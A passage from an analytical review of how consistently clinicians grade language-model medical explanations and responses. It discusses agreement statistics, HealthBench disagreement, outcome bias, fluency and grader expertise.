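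Two other studies graded whole documents. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, put 22 patients' questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery to five public chatbots in May 2026. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, had nine physicians grade 150 German-language hospital discharge notes written by Mixtral and Llama 3.1 models.

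| Study | What the graders scored | Graders per item | Percent agreement | Other statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | Explanations, 34 cases | 2 | – | κ 0.470 (image), 0.562 (knowledge), 0.698 (reasoning) |
| *Comparative Diagnostic Performance* (heart tracings) | Explanations, 40 by GPT-4o and 37 by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 87.5% and 91.9% | Weighted κ 0.76 and 0.67 |
| Chen and colleagues (anaesthesia) | Explanations, 40 cases | 2 | At least 87.5% | κ 0.22 to 0.44; AC1 0.85 to 0.87 |
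| Ajmal M. and colleagues | Explanations together with final answers | 2 | – | ICC 0.802 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Answers | 10 | 84.1% | Mean κ 0.612 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Whole responses to patients, for fit with guidelines | 2 | 98.2% | Weighted κ 0.491 (interval from just below 0 to 1.00) |
| Burn and colleagues | Whole discharge notes | 9 | – | α 0.326 |
| IDEA | Whole admission notes by human trainees | – | – | ICC 0.53 to 0.64 |
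| R-IDEA | Whole admission notes by human trainees | 3 | – | ICC 0.84 |

The figures for IDEA and its revision come from Jiang and colleagues' review. The table has no figures for explanations of correct answers alone, for which kappa would probably be lower.

The anaesthesia study closely resembles the worked example. When its two anaesthetists judged whether each explanation fitted the classification, they said yes 73 times and no seven times. Given the published agreement statistics, this is only possible if both accepted 34 explanations, they split over five, and both rejected one. Kappa for this question is 0.22 to 0.25 and AC1 is 0.85. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between kappa and the raw agreement to the large number of top ratings, and they advise reading the two statistics together. That is sensible, but the counts are more informative than either statistic because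 they show that the anaesthetists agreed on only one bad explanation.

The problem is even more extreme in the vascular study. Two vascular surgeons scored 110 responses from 0 to 2 for agreement with clinical guidelines, and after a senior colleague settled their differences, 107 had the top score. The published figures imply that both surgeons marked down one response and that each marked down one other. Without the response they both marked down, kappa would drop just below zero, which explains why the confidence interval covers nearly the whole range from chance to perfect agreement. The study had too few bad responses to show whether these surgeons would agree about them.

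The same surgeons had much higher agreement coefficients on scales with more varied scores. For DISCERN, a questionnaire on the quality of patient information with totals from 16 to 80, their ICC was 0.940. When they scored whether responses displayed details such as authorship and sources, their weighted kappa was 0.898, even though they gave identical scores less often than on the guideline scale (89.1% versus 98.2%).

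In Jin and colleagues' study, the two physicians agreed more about GPT-4V's reasoning than about its image descriptions, but with 34 cases, each kappa probably has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so the order could easily be different in a larger sample. The physicians had also answered the questions themselves from memory, and their kappa for those answers was 0.523. They agreed only about as well on the model's image descriptions and medical knowledge, even though they had the journal's answer and explanation when judging them.

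In the heart-tracing study, the two clinicians gave the same grade more often for Gemini's explanations than for GPT-4o's, but kappa was lower for Gemini. Gemini's final grades were spread quite widely, with many at both ends of the scale, so a lopsided set of grades probably doesn't explain the lower kappa. If the clinicians kept the grades on which they had already agreed, 34 matches out of 37 should give a kappa of at least 0.79 under any of the usual weightings, so the published 0.67 may be wrong. The study calls its kappa of 0.76 for GPT-4o weighted, but the published counts give that figure with the ordinary unweighted formula.

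### What separates high figures from low ones

Training graders seems to improve agreement. In *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability*, the lead investigator went through students' notes with each team of graders, and the teams compared batches of sample notes until they agreed on how to score them. Their ICCs then ranged from 0.773 to 0.978. Ajmal M. and colleagues also held a calibration phase, in which graders learned to apply the scale the same way. Burn and colleagues gave their nine physicians only written instructions and got an alpha of 0.326.

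But training can't explain all the differences in the table. The ten German-speaking physicians reached a mean kappa of 0.612 without discussion or calibration, while the vascular surgeons practised on borderline examples beforehand and reached only 0.491 on the guideline scale. Training can also produce agreement on a bad rule. If a team decides that explanations needn't rule out other diagnoses, its members will agree closely but all miss the Argyll Robertson problem.

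Agreement also depends on the number of categories. Graders have more ways to differ on a five-point scale than on a yes/no question, and a clinician who hesitates between 3 and 4 before choosing 3 may not seriously disagree with a colleague who chooses 4. Merging neighbouring categories can't lower percent agreement and usually raises it, but it may not raise kappa, because the merged category may contain almost all the items.

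Physicians scored the discharge notes on nine items, each from 1 to 5, so some of the disagreement could come from the scale. Burn and colleagues partly checked this by measuring how often two physicians favoured the same model's note. Pairs agreed 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so physicians disagreed quite often even about which note was better. The study also reports a Kendall's W, which measures agreement on rankings from 0 to 1, of 0.009. That figure is hard to believe, because nine people ranking items at random would get about 0.11 on average.

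Differences in quality between the items raise the figures, as the vascular study shows. Philipp and colleagues found a milder effect when the same ten physicians rated two models. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, which was right only 13.6% of the time, percent agreement was 89.1% and mean kappa was 0.618. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, whose answers were more mixed, percent agreement was lower at 82.9%, but mean kappa was slightly higher at 0.656.

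Ajmal M. and colleagues deliberately varied their material by removing clues from each case in steps. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% with the full story to 32.5% with the least information. Graders can easily tell good from bad in such a set, which favours a high ICC. The discharge notes may have been more alike, since the five combinations of model and method had median scores from about 28 to 33 on a scale of 9 to 45.

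Agreement also depends on what clinicians are asked to judge. In the German study, physicians had an alpha of 0.598 on whether answers were correct but only 0.208 on whether questions were easy, medium or hard. They had a reference answer and a definition of "correct" for the first task, but relied on their own impressions for the second.

Finally, some agreement figures look high because they reflect the combined judgments of several graders. Philipp and colleagues found a mean kappa of 0.612 between pairs of physicians, but 0.709 when they compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, using the same grades. A majority view is more stable than any one physician's because individual errors and habits partly cancel out.

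The same happens with the ICC. If a single grader's scores have an ICC of r, the average of k graders has an ICC of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If a single grader's ICC is 0.5, the average of four graders' scores therefore has an ICC of 0.8. Some comparisons in the table are uncertain because the papers don't say which form of ICC they report. Ajmal M. and colleagues report 0.802, but their methods mention only kappa and alpha. If 0.802 is for the average of two graders, the figure for one grader is 0.67. Jiang and colleagues quote 0.84 for R-IDEA. If that is for the average of three graders, the figure for one grader is 0.64, no better than the highest figure for the original IDEA. R-IDEA's more detailed scoring descriptions may well have improved agreement, but the two scales' figures alone don't prove that they did.

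### Verbal labels

Researchers often translate these numbers into words. The most popular scale comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

| Kappa | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. Crossing 0.60 does not make a set of grades safe to use, and the labels don't account for how many explanations were faulty. In the simulated example, two clinicians with a fixed error rate of 5% went from "substantial" to "moderate" agreement only because the model improved. Chen and colleagues describe the same agreement between their graders as "fair to moderate" by kappa and "substantial to almost perfect" by AC1.

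Papers label the same ICC values differently. *Integrated care pathways on dementia in Italy* calls values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. *Catering to the patient*, a study of a tool for assessing medical students, calls anything above 0.5 strong. The eye-surgery study requires more than 0.7 for a new scale to count as reliable. IDEA's 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning is therefore moderate by the first standard, strong by the second and inadequate by the third.

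How much disagreement is acceptable depends on how the ratings will be used. Jiang and colleagues consider IDEA's figures good enough for giving students feedback but not for making high-stakes decisions about them. Similarly, a developer comparing two models over hundreds of explanations can accept a fairly low kappa, provided the graders' errors are random and don't favour one model. The same kappa would be a serious problem if one clinician's verdict decided whether a particular explanation went into a textbook.

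## Why do clinicians disagree?

Two clinicians may grade an explanation differently because one missed an error, or because they have different ideas of what a good explanation contains. An agreement statistic such as kappa can't distinguish these causes. To find the reason, researchers have analysed very large sets of grades and asked graders to explain their grades.

The largest set comes from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians judged whether models' responses met particular criteria, for example on emergency referrals or on asking for missing context. The data contain 60,896 of these yes/no judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 pairs of one response and one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. About 94% of pairs had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are between two physicians.

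These physicians graded whole responses to users, not just explanations, so the percentages may not apply to explanations of exam answers. Some of the reasons for disagreement probably still apply.

### What the leftover variance contains

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, fitted a statistical model to physicians' yes/no labels. The model estimates each physician's general leniency and each criterion's general difficulty, and how much of the variation in the labels leniency and difficulty each account for.

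| Source | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Physicians account for a small but not negligible share of the variance. Their variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. With an average pass rate of about 76%, a fairly strict physician would pass 69% of cases and a fairly lenient one 82%. That difference could noticeably change the result of a study with one grader. Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench, though. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 of a percentage point.

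They describe the remaining 81.8% of the variance as variability in how physicians respond to particular cases, and conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case. But the model has no term for the case itself, so the remaining share also includes real differences in quality between responses. Suppose two physicians judge ten responses on one criterion, and both pass the same five and fail the same five. Although they agree on every response, the model would leave 100% of the variance unexplained, because they are equally lenient and there is only one criterion.

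The published figures allow a rough correction. When two physicians judge each case, the average variance within cases is half the proportion of pairs that disagree. About 22% of pairs disagree, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. The other 39% lies between cases. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of that, and the remaining 23 or so reflect differences between responses that both physicians recognised. Only about 59 of the 81.8 points are therefore disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha for these data is just under 0.4, slightly better than for the German discharge notes.

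Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled which cases split the physicians. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. The rest is hard to interpret, because if every case had the same 22.5% chance of a split, all the variance would be unexplained even though there would be nothing more to discover.

Researchers can't yet reliably predict from a response and its criterion whether two physicians will disagree. Given one case that split the physicians and one that didn't, a model using features such as the response's length and the criterion's wording picked out the split case 58% of the time. A model using a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance.

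### Level noise and pattern noise

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret their results with terms from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation in professional judgment. Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how people react to particular cases. One clinician might reject any explanation that fails to rule out other diagnoses but forgive a slightly wrong lab value, while a colleague does the opposite. The two could have identical pass rates and still disagree often. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same thing at different times.

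The 2.4% for physicians is a reasonable measure of level noise. The 81.8% includes real differences as well as pattern and occasion noise, so it doesn't measure those two kinds of noise alone, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it does. Even the corrected figure of about 59% can't be divided between pattern and occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Occasion noise could be large. In a study Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

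One result from HealthBench does point to stable personal patterns. When the researchers added a term for each pairing of physician and criterion, it took about half of the criterion's share, or roughly 8% of all variance. That is about three times the share for general leniency. Physicians therefore seem to differ more in how they apply particular criteria than in how strict they are overall. (It also makes 23 points a low estimate of the real differences in the leftover share, because some of the disagreement now belongs to these pairings.)

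### Middling responses

Physicians disagreed most about responses of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the proportion of judgments that were passes. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the lowest group, where fewer than half the judgments were passes, and on 1.9% of cases where more than 94% were passes.

Part of this effect is arithmetic, because clinicians can disagree about a response only if some pass it and others fail it. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out the case in question. The effect remained but was much weaker, explaining about 3% of the variation.

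They also conclude that physicians agree about clearly bad responses, but the evidence for this is weaker. The lowest group combines terrible responses with ones that nearly half the physicians would pass, so the conclusion depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

The finding is still plausible, and it matters for explanations of correct answers. Graders disagree about explanations like the one for the leukaemia question, which included the decisive fact but not why it was decisive. They would probably agree about an explanation that recommended the wrong chemotherapy.

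### Missing information

A separate group of physicians had labelled some HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases with these labels.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
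| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Physicians had 2.55 times the odds of disagreeing when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, but practically the same odds when the medicine itself was uncertain. The odds are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree.

Graders may disagree because they make different assumptions about facts the user leaves out. If a user asks about a headache without giving their age, one physician may picture a healthy student and another a 70-year-old, and a reassuring response would suit only the student. If so, researchers could reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts. Borgohain and Mariathas consider this the most promising remedy, though the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

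But the analysis compares different prompts and doesn't seem to adjust for the criteria used to grade them. Physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 19.2% of cases about hedging (expressing suitable caution). If they more often judged the prompts with missing context on whether the model should have asked a question, that criterion could have caused the disagreement.

Physicians can agree that a response should admit that the evidence is weak and still disagree about which treatment to choose. The odds ratio of 1.01 for medical uncertainty therefore doesn't show that they would agree about an explanation that defends one side of a medical controversy.

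In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash replied to the shortened versions. Two independent clinicians then judged whether 50 of the replies dealt appropriately with the missing information, for instance by asking a question. One clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%. They agreed on 74% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.47.

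Those percentages imply 13 disagreements, and in 11 of them the same clinician was stricter. Differences in leniency explain little of the disagreement among HealthBench's 186 physicians, but they can account for most of the disagreement between two particular clinicians.

The gap between the two clinicians depended heavily on where the message was cut off. When the cut fell in the middle of a word, the stricter clinician accepted 16 of 38 replies and the other accepted 26. When it fell at a natural break, the stricter clinician accepted 10 of 12 and the other accepted 9. Perhaps the stricter clinician expected a model to notice that a message had obviously broken off, while the other cared more about whether the reply was safe. Afrasyab didn't have the clinicians grade replies to the full messages, so the experiment can't show how much disagreement the cuts caused.

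### Rules and preferred practice

Clinicians who picture the same patient can also disagree about whether a missing fact matters. One example is *OpenMTB-Audit*, a test for which Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a recommended treatment based on the tumour's genetics. The task is to label each recommendation Supported, Partially Supported, Unsupported or Insufficient Information.

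Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases. Oncologist A matched the test's labels on all 50, but Oncologist B matched them on 34. Ten of the cases lacked critical information by design, and B labelled only one of them Insufficient Information. The two therefore disagreed on nine of these ten cases, compared with seven of the other 40.

Ashrafi and colleagues examined the oncologists' written reasons and found three recurring patterns:

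- In seven cases, B accepted a treatment on the available genetic evidence, although the case didn't give details such as earlier treatments or how well the patient coped with daily activities. The rules required both.
- In three cases, the drug crizotinib had approval for the patient's type of tumour, but the oncologists differed over whether an approved drug had to be the best choice to count as fully supported.
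- In two cases, the patient was very frail. The rules called for further review, while the alternative was to judge how well patients tolerate that particular drug.

Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that A may have applied the definitions strictly while B interpreted the cases according to preferred practice. If so, the two oncologists could disagree without either being mistaken about the medicine. A's perfect score makes this explanation likely, since a specialist relying on personal judgment would probably not match someone else's rules all 50 times. A's agreement is therefore evidence that an expert can follow the rules, but only weak evidence that the rules are right.

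The oncologists labelled recommendations, not a model's explanations. Two oncologists would also probably agree more often on ordinary cases, since the team deliberately included many difficult ones. But the same division could easily arise with explanations. If a rubric requires every explanation to rule out the main alternatives, one grader will fail an explanation that doesn't, while another will pass it because the diagnosis was obvious.

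### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked graders why they had disagreed. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, after a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences. Agreement was still very low, with single-rater ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295.

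The lowest figure was for boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the model's limits and advises professional help. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C said a high score required the response to explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

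Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't reconcile. They describe psychiatrist A as putting safety first, B as caring most about whether the user will go on to seek help, and C as concerned with the user's culture and circumstances.

A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the scoring guide doesn't cover every kind of response. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A response that recommends seeing a doctor, has no disclaimer and doesn't overstep fits neither description. C seems to have focused on the missing disclaimer and A on the referral. If the form had separate questions for these, the two would probably have agreed on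 what each response contained. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, which is a difference in values.

C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, averaging 4.73 and 4.78, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most potential for harm. But in their scoring guide, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the guide, C saw the least harm of the three and was strict only about other qualities. That would be pattern noise, and it would not fit well with the idea that C has one consistently demanding philosophy.

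The ICCs for harm are low partly because the scores are so close to the maximum. Kappa tends to be low for explanations of right answers for the same reason.

The study's other main finding is that psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous topics. Their scores differed from their average by 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and by 0.461 points for responses about ADHD. This 0.14-point difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

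The interviews are still valuable, because no one could have learned from the scores alone what Rater C was looking for. They also support the idea that graders fill gaps differently. Rater B said they had to imagine the person receiving each response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

### Specialty, region and experience

There is little evidence that researchers can predict disagreement from clinicians' backgrounds, which they could partly do if backgrounds were the main cause. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often on cases in their own specialty as on others. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect of specialty.

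Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, had better information about specialties and a task closer to grading explanations. Their 37 physicians scored analyses of nine patient cases on seven measures, including the soundness of the reasoning. Six models and doctors of differing experience wrote the analyses. Physicians who knew the specialty gave slightly lower scores than those who didn't, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

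The physicians' scores agreed least on three rare conditions, and Xu and colleagues suggest that difficulty was the cause. But the physicians' overall rankings of the analyses were among the most consistent in the study for one of those conditions, and among the least consistent for a common heart condition. Physicians can apparently agree on which analysis is best without agreeing on its particular merits.

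It remains unclear whether clinicians' preferences vary by region. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 physicians between March and May 2025. Each physician ranked answers from GPT-4, Meta AI and a verified physician to three patients' questions posted on Reddit. On average, physicians in most regions ranked GPT-4 first, while those in Europe and the "Americas" category preferred Meta AI. But each of those two groups consisted of a single physician, and the paper gives Meta AI's European average as 1.33 in the abstract and 1.67 in the main text.

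Differences by experience were also small. GPT-4's average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.58 among physicians with less than five years in practice and 1.56 among those with 10 to 15 years. The second group had only six physicians, and Brooks and colleagues did not test for significance. Every group ranked the human physicians' answers last on average. Physicians ranked the answers by preference, so even a clear regional difference wouldn't have shown that physicians in different places disagree about whether an explanation is sound.

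### Settling disagreements or keeping them

Most researchers want one grade per explanation, so they settle disagreements between clinicians. The two clinicians who graded the heart tracings agreed on a final grade for each explanation. Philipp and colleagues used the majority view as the official label. When two physicians didn't produce a majority, another physician graded the same answers independently.

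The best argument for discussion is that some graders miss errors. Suppose an explanation contains a subtle false statement, and each of three clinicians independently has a 40% chance of noticing it. A majority will notice it only 35% of the time, and a clinician who notices it alone will be outvoted. If they discuss the explanation, and anyone who noticed the error can convince the others by pointing to it, the group will identify it 78% of the time.

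Other researchers want to keep disagreement as information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), reject the assumption that every item has one true label. They trace disagreement to ambiguous material and incomplete instructions as well as to differences between people. On this view, a split can alert researchers to a badly worded criterion, a warning they would lose by publishing only the final label. Basile and colleagues, in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), argue that evaluations should represent disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. A developer could then distinguish a response that every clinician rejected from one that a minority would defend.

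Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could have settled their psychiatrists' differences. They argue that discussion assumes there is a correct answer to find, that one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible position, and that long discussions may produce conformity. Averaging can also produce a rating that matches neither psychiatrist's view. If psychiatrist A gives a response a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the scoring guide defines as a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive response. Jafari and colleagues would instead ask experts to state their clinical approach before they start, then report ratings separately for each approach.

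These arguments are strong for questions of standards, such as whether an AI must always include a disclaimer, but weak for questions of fact that a textbook can settle, such as whether a drug dose is wrong. Explanations of exam answers usually involve more disputes about fact, because the answer is known and graders often have a reference explanation. Whether a missing step matters, however, is more often a question of standards.

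A study can settle disagreements and still keep a record of them. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist reviewed every question on which two annotators of cancer patients' records had disagreed, chose a final answer, and classified the disagreement. One category was for slips that wouldn't change a clinical decision, another for conclusions that would lead to different care, and a third for questions or evidence with more than one defensible interpretation. Readers can then see how many of the final answers involved a choice between reasonable views.

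Keeping disagreement is of limited use when there are only two graders. A one-to-one split in HealthBench could mean that half of all physicians would reject the response, or that one unusual physician happened to grade it. But even two graders' separate totals can be worth publishing. In Afrasyab's study, the clinicians' grades gave failure rates of 48% and 30% for the same 50 replies, and a reader who saw only one figure would not know the other was possible.

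## What sways a clinician's verdict besides the quality of the explanation?

Agreement statistics can't detect an influence that pushes every grader in the same direction, such as generosity towards explanations of correct answers. To find one, researchers have to keep the reasoning the same and change something else, such as what the grader knows about the answer. Some of the clearest experiments of this kind tested how doctors judge other doctors.

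### Knowledge of the right answer

Graders can usually see the answer key, and often a reference explanation too. These help them catch errors but may also cause outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the anaesthetists judged the care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

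Caplan and colleagues varied how badly the patient fared, whereas an answer key tells a grader whether the conclusion was right. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel. In June 2023, 62 doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam read six cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. In every case the trainee settled on one diagnosis and never considered or tested for the other. One trainee, for example, treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without thinking of a blood clot in the lung. This case had two versions that differed only in the ending. In one, the patient recovered on antibiotics, so the diagnosis was right. In the other, the patient got worse because of an undetected clot.

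The supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the diagnosis turned out to be right and 5.25 when it turned out to be wrong. The lowest passing mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the outcome alone moved the average from a pass to a fail. Supervisors also made more criticisms when the diagnosis was wrong (2.35 per case, compared with 1.80). About 97% of their comments were about the trainee's process, even though it was identical in both versions. Scoring the trainee again after writing the comments made no significant difference. Asking graders to explain their marks may therefore neither reveal outcome bias nor remove it.

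In the version with the good ending, the trainee reached the right answer with a faulty explanation. The trainee never ruled out the main alternative, which is the same mistake GPT-4V made with the Argyll Robertson pupil. The supervisors were more forgiving of this gap when the answer was right.

Two other studies also found that outcomes sway physicians' judgments. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016) asked physicians to look for cognitive biases, or habitual thinking errors, in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians reported twice as many when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered the ratings in all but a headache case, in which the researchers had designed the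 care to be excellent. This is only one case, but it suggests that outcomes sway graders most when the quality of the reasoning is open to dispute.

If the same thing happens with models, graders who have the answer key will be too lenient on explanations of right answers, and the published fault rates for those explanations will be too low. A direct test would have two groups of clinicians grade the same explanations, one with the key and one without. Jin and colleagues gave all their physicians the key, and it isn't clear that anyone has made this comparison for models' explanations. The effect could be smaller than in Rotterdam, because a supervisor may blame a trainee for harming a patient more than a grader would blame a model for missing an exam question. A wrong answer also doesn't always lower the grade. In Chau and colleagues' dental study, the specialists accepted the explanations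 for a third of GPT-4's wrong answers.

Without the answer key, physicians grading explanations might reject a sound one because they disagree with its conclusion. Jin and colleagues' physicians got 46 of the 207 picture questions wrong from memory, and GPT-4V got 36 of those 46 right. So for about a fifth of GPT-4V's 169 right answers, the physician who graded the explanation had at first chosen a different answer.

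The answer key can also be wrong. For *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), medical experts reviewed questions that GPT-5 and GPT-4o had got wrong according to the official answers. In several cases, the experts thought GPT-5's answer was better than the official one. For one patient, the key gave the fever syndrome PFAPA, while GPT-5 gave the more specific "Adult PFAPA syndrome". A grader who trusted the key completely would have looked for a nonexistent fault in GPT-5's explanation.

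### Clear writing

Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a grader could mistake good prose for good reasoning. In their CLExEval study, Ajmal M. and colleagues had graders score the two separately. They took 40 rare cases from published reports and made five versions of each:

- the full report
- the report without the name of the disease
- a version that also lacked the strongest clue to the diagnosis
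- a version without the two strongest clues
- a version in which clinicians had removed or generalised most of the useful details, such as the patient's age, the timing of events and findings specific to the disease

GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1 each wrote out its reasoning and a diagnosis for all 200 versions. Two graders scored every response on seven dimensions, for a total of 5,600 scores. Each score ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Two of the dimensions were diagnostic precision, which covered how accurate and specific the final diagnosis was, and communication, which covered clarity, structure and professional presentation.

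With the least information, diagnostic precision averaged 0.453, but GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.881 for communication. Ajmal M. and colleagues describe this gap as an "evaluation illusion", in which a fluent explanation seems clinically convincing although the diagnosis is wrong. But their human graders were not fooled about the diagnoses. Precision was low precisely because the graders marked so many diagnoses wrong. Under the rubric, a clearly written wrong answer should score high for communication and low for precision, so the gap shows that graders could keep the two apart. (The language models that the team tried as graders did much worse at this.)

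Fluency could still have affected the scores for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini never scored below 0.5 for the depth of its justification, even when its diagnosis was wrong, while HuatuoGPT-o1 often got 0.25. Ajmal M. and colleagues think that plausible writing hid GPT-4o-mini's errors. But the graders may have been right to give it credit. The later versions no longer included the clues that pointed to the real disease, so a different diagnosis may sometimes have been the most reasonable.

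Communication and precision were also correlated (0.482). Perhaps a model writes more clearly when it has more information, or perhaps a correct diagnosis made the graders like the prose more. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because removing clues changed both what the models had to say and how they said it. To test fluency alone, researchers could rewrite an explanation in a clumsier style, keep every claim the same, and give the two versions to different clinicians.

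Experts can find an explanation fairly coherent while knowing that its answer is wrong. Hou and colleagues showed four medical experts each question, the official answer, and the answers and brief explanations from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, without saying which model was which. On a scale from 1 (illogical) to 5 (highly coherent), GPT-5's explanations averaged 3.38 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.93, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Although the experts rated the explanations as moderately coherent on average, they still attributed about 60% of each model's failures to errors of reasoning.

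GPT-5's lead is hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues describe the questions as "mispredicted" but don't specify whether both models had to be wrong. The experts had the official answers, so if GPT-4o was wrong more often in the sample, outcome bias could explain some of the difference. Some of GPT-5's supposedly wrong answers were also defensible. But if the lead is real, incoherence is becoming a less useful warning sign, and graders will depend more on their medical knowledge.

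### The grader's own knowledge

As mentioned earlier, the physicians in Jin and colleagues' study who answered more questions correctly also found more hidden faults. The evidence is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of physicians and d is the difference between a physician's places in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The exact figure was 0.917. If there were no ties, the squared differences added up to 10, while unrelated rankings of nine physicians would average 120.

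With only nine physicians, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.98. Even 0.65 is fairly strong, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The differences between specialties are a more serious problem. Suppose the eye questions were easy for an eye doctor but depended on small details that GPT-4V tended to misdescribe. The eye doctor would then be near the top of both rankings without being a better grader than the cardiologist.

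Some of the fault rates are also based on very few answers. Neurology and cardiology had 13 questions each, compared with 34 in dermatology. If GPT-4V got about 11 of the neurology questions right, one extra fault would raise the neurologist's rate by nine percentage points.

Diligence could produce the same pattern as ability, because a physician who took care with the questions probably took care with the explanations too. Approving an explanation was also quicker than criticising it, because the form required a written reason only for ratings below "Correct". Researchers could separate ability from specialty by having physicians of differing ability grade the same explanations.

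In *ChatGPT as a Source for Patient Information on Patellofemoral Surgery* (2024), Frodl, Fuchs and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) 12 questions about kneecap problems in April 2024. Four specialists, a group of doctors from other fields such as gynaecology and anaesthesia, and a group of laypeople all scored the same answers out of 40. The specialists averaged 29.3 and everyone else averaged 35.3. The other doctors averaged about 35 and the laypeople about 34, so medical training outside the field seems to have made little difference.

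The specialists also scored answers to advanced questions about three points lower than answers to basic ones, while the other graders scored both kinds almost identically. We would expect this if ChatGPT did worse on advanced questions and only specialists could tell.

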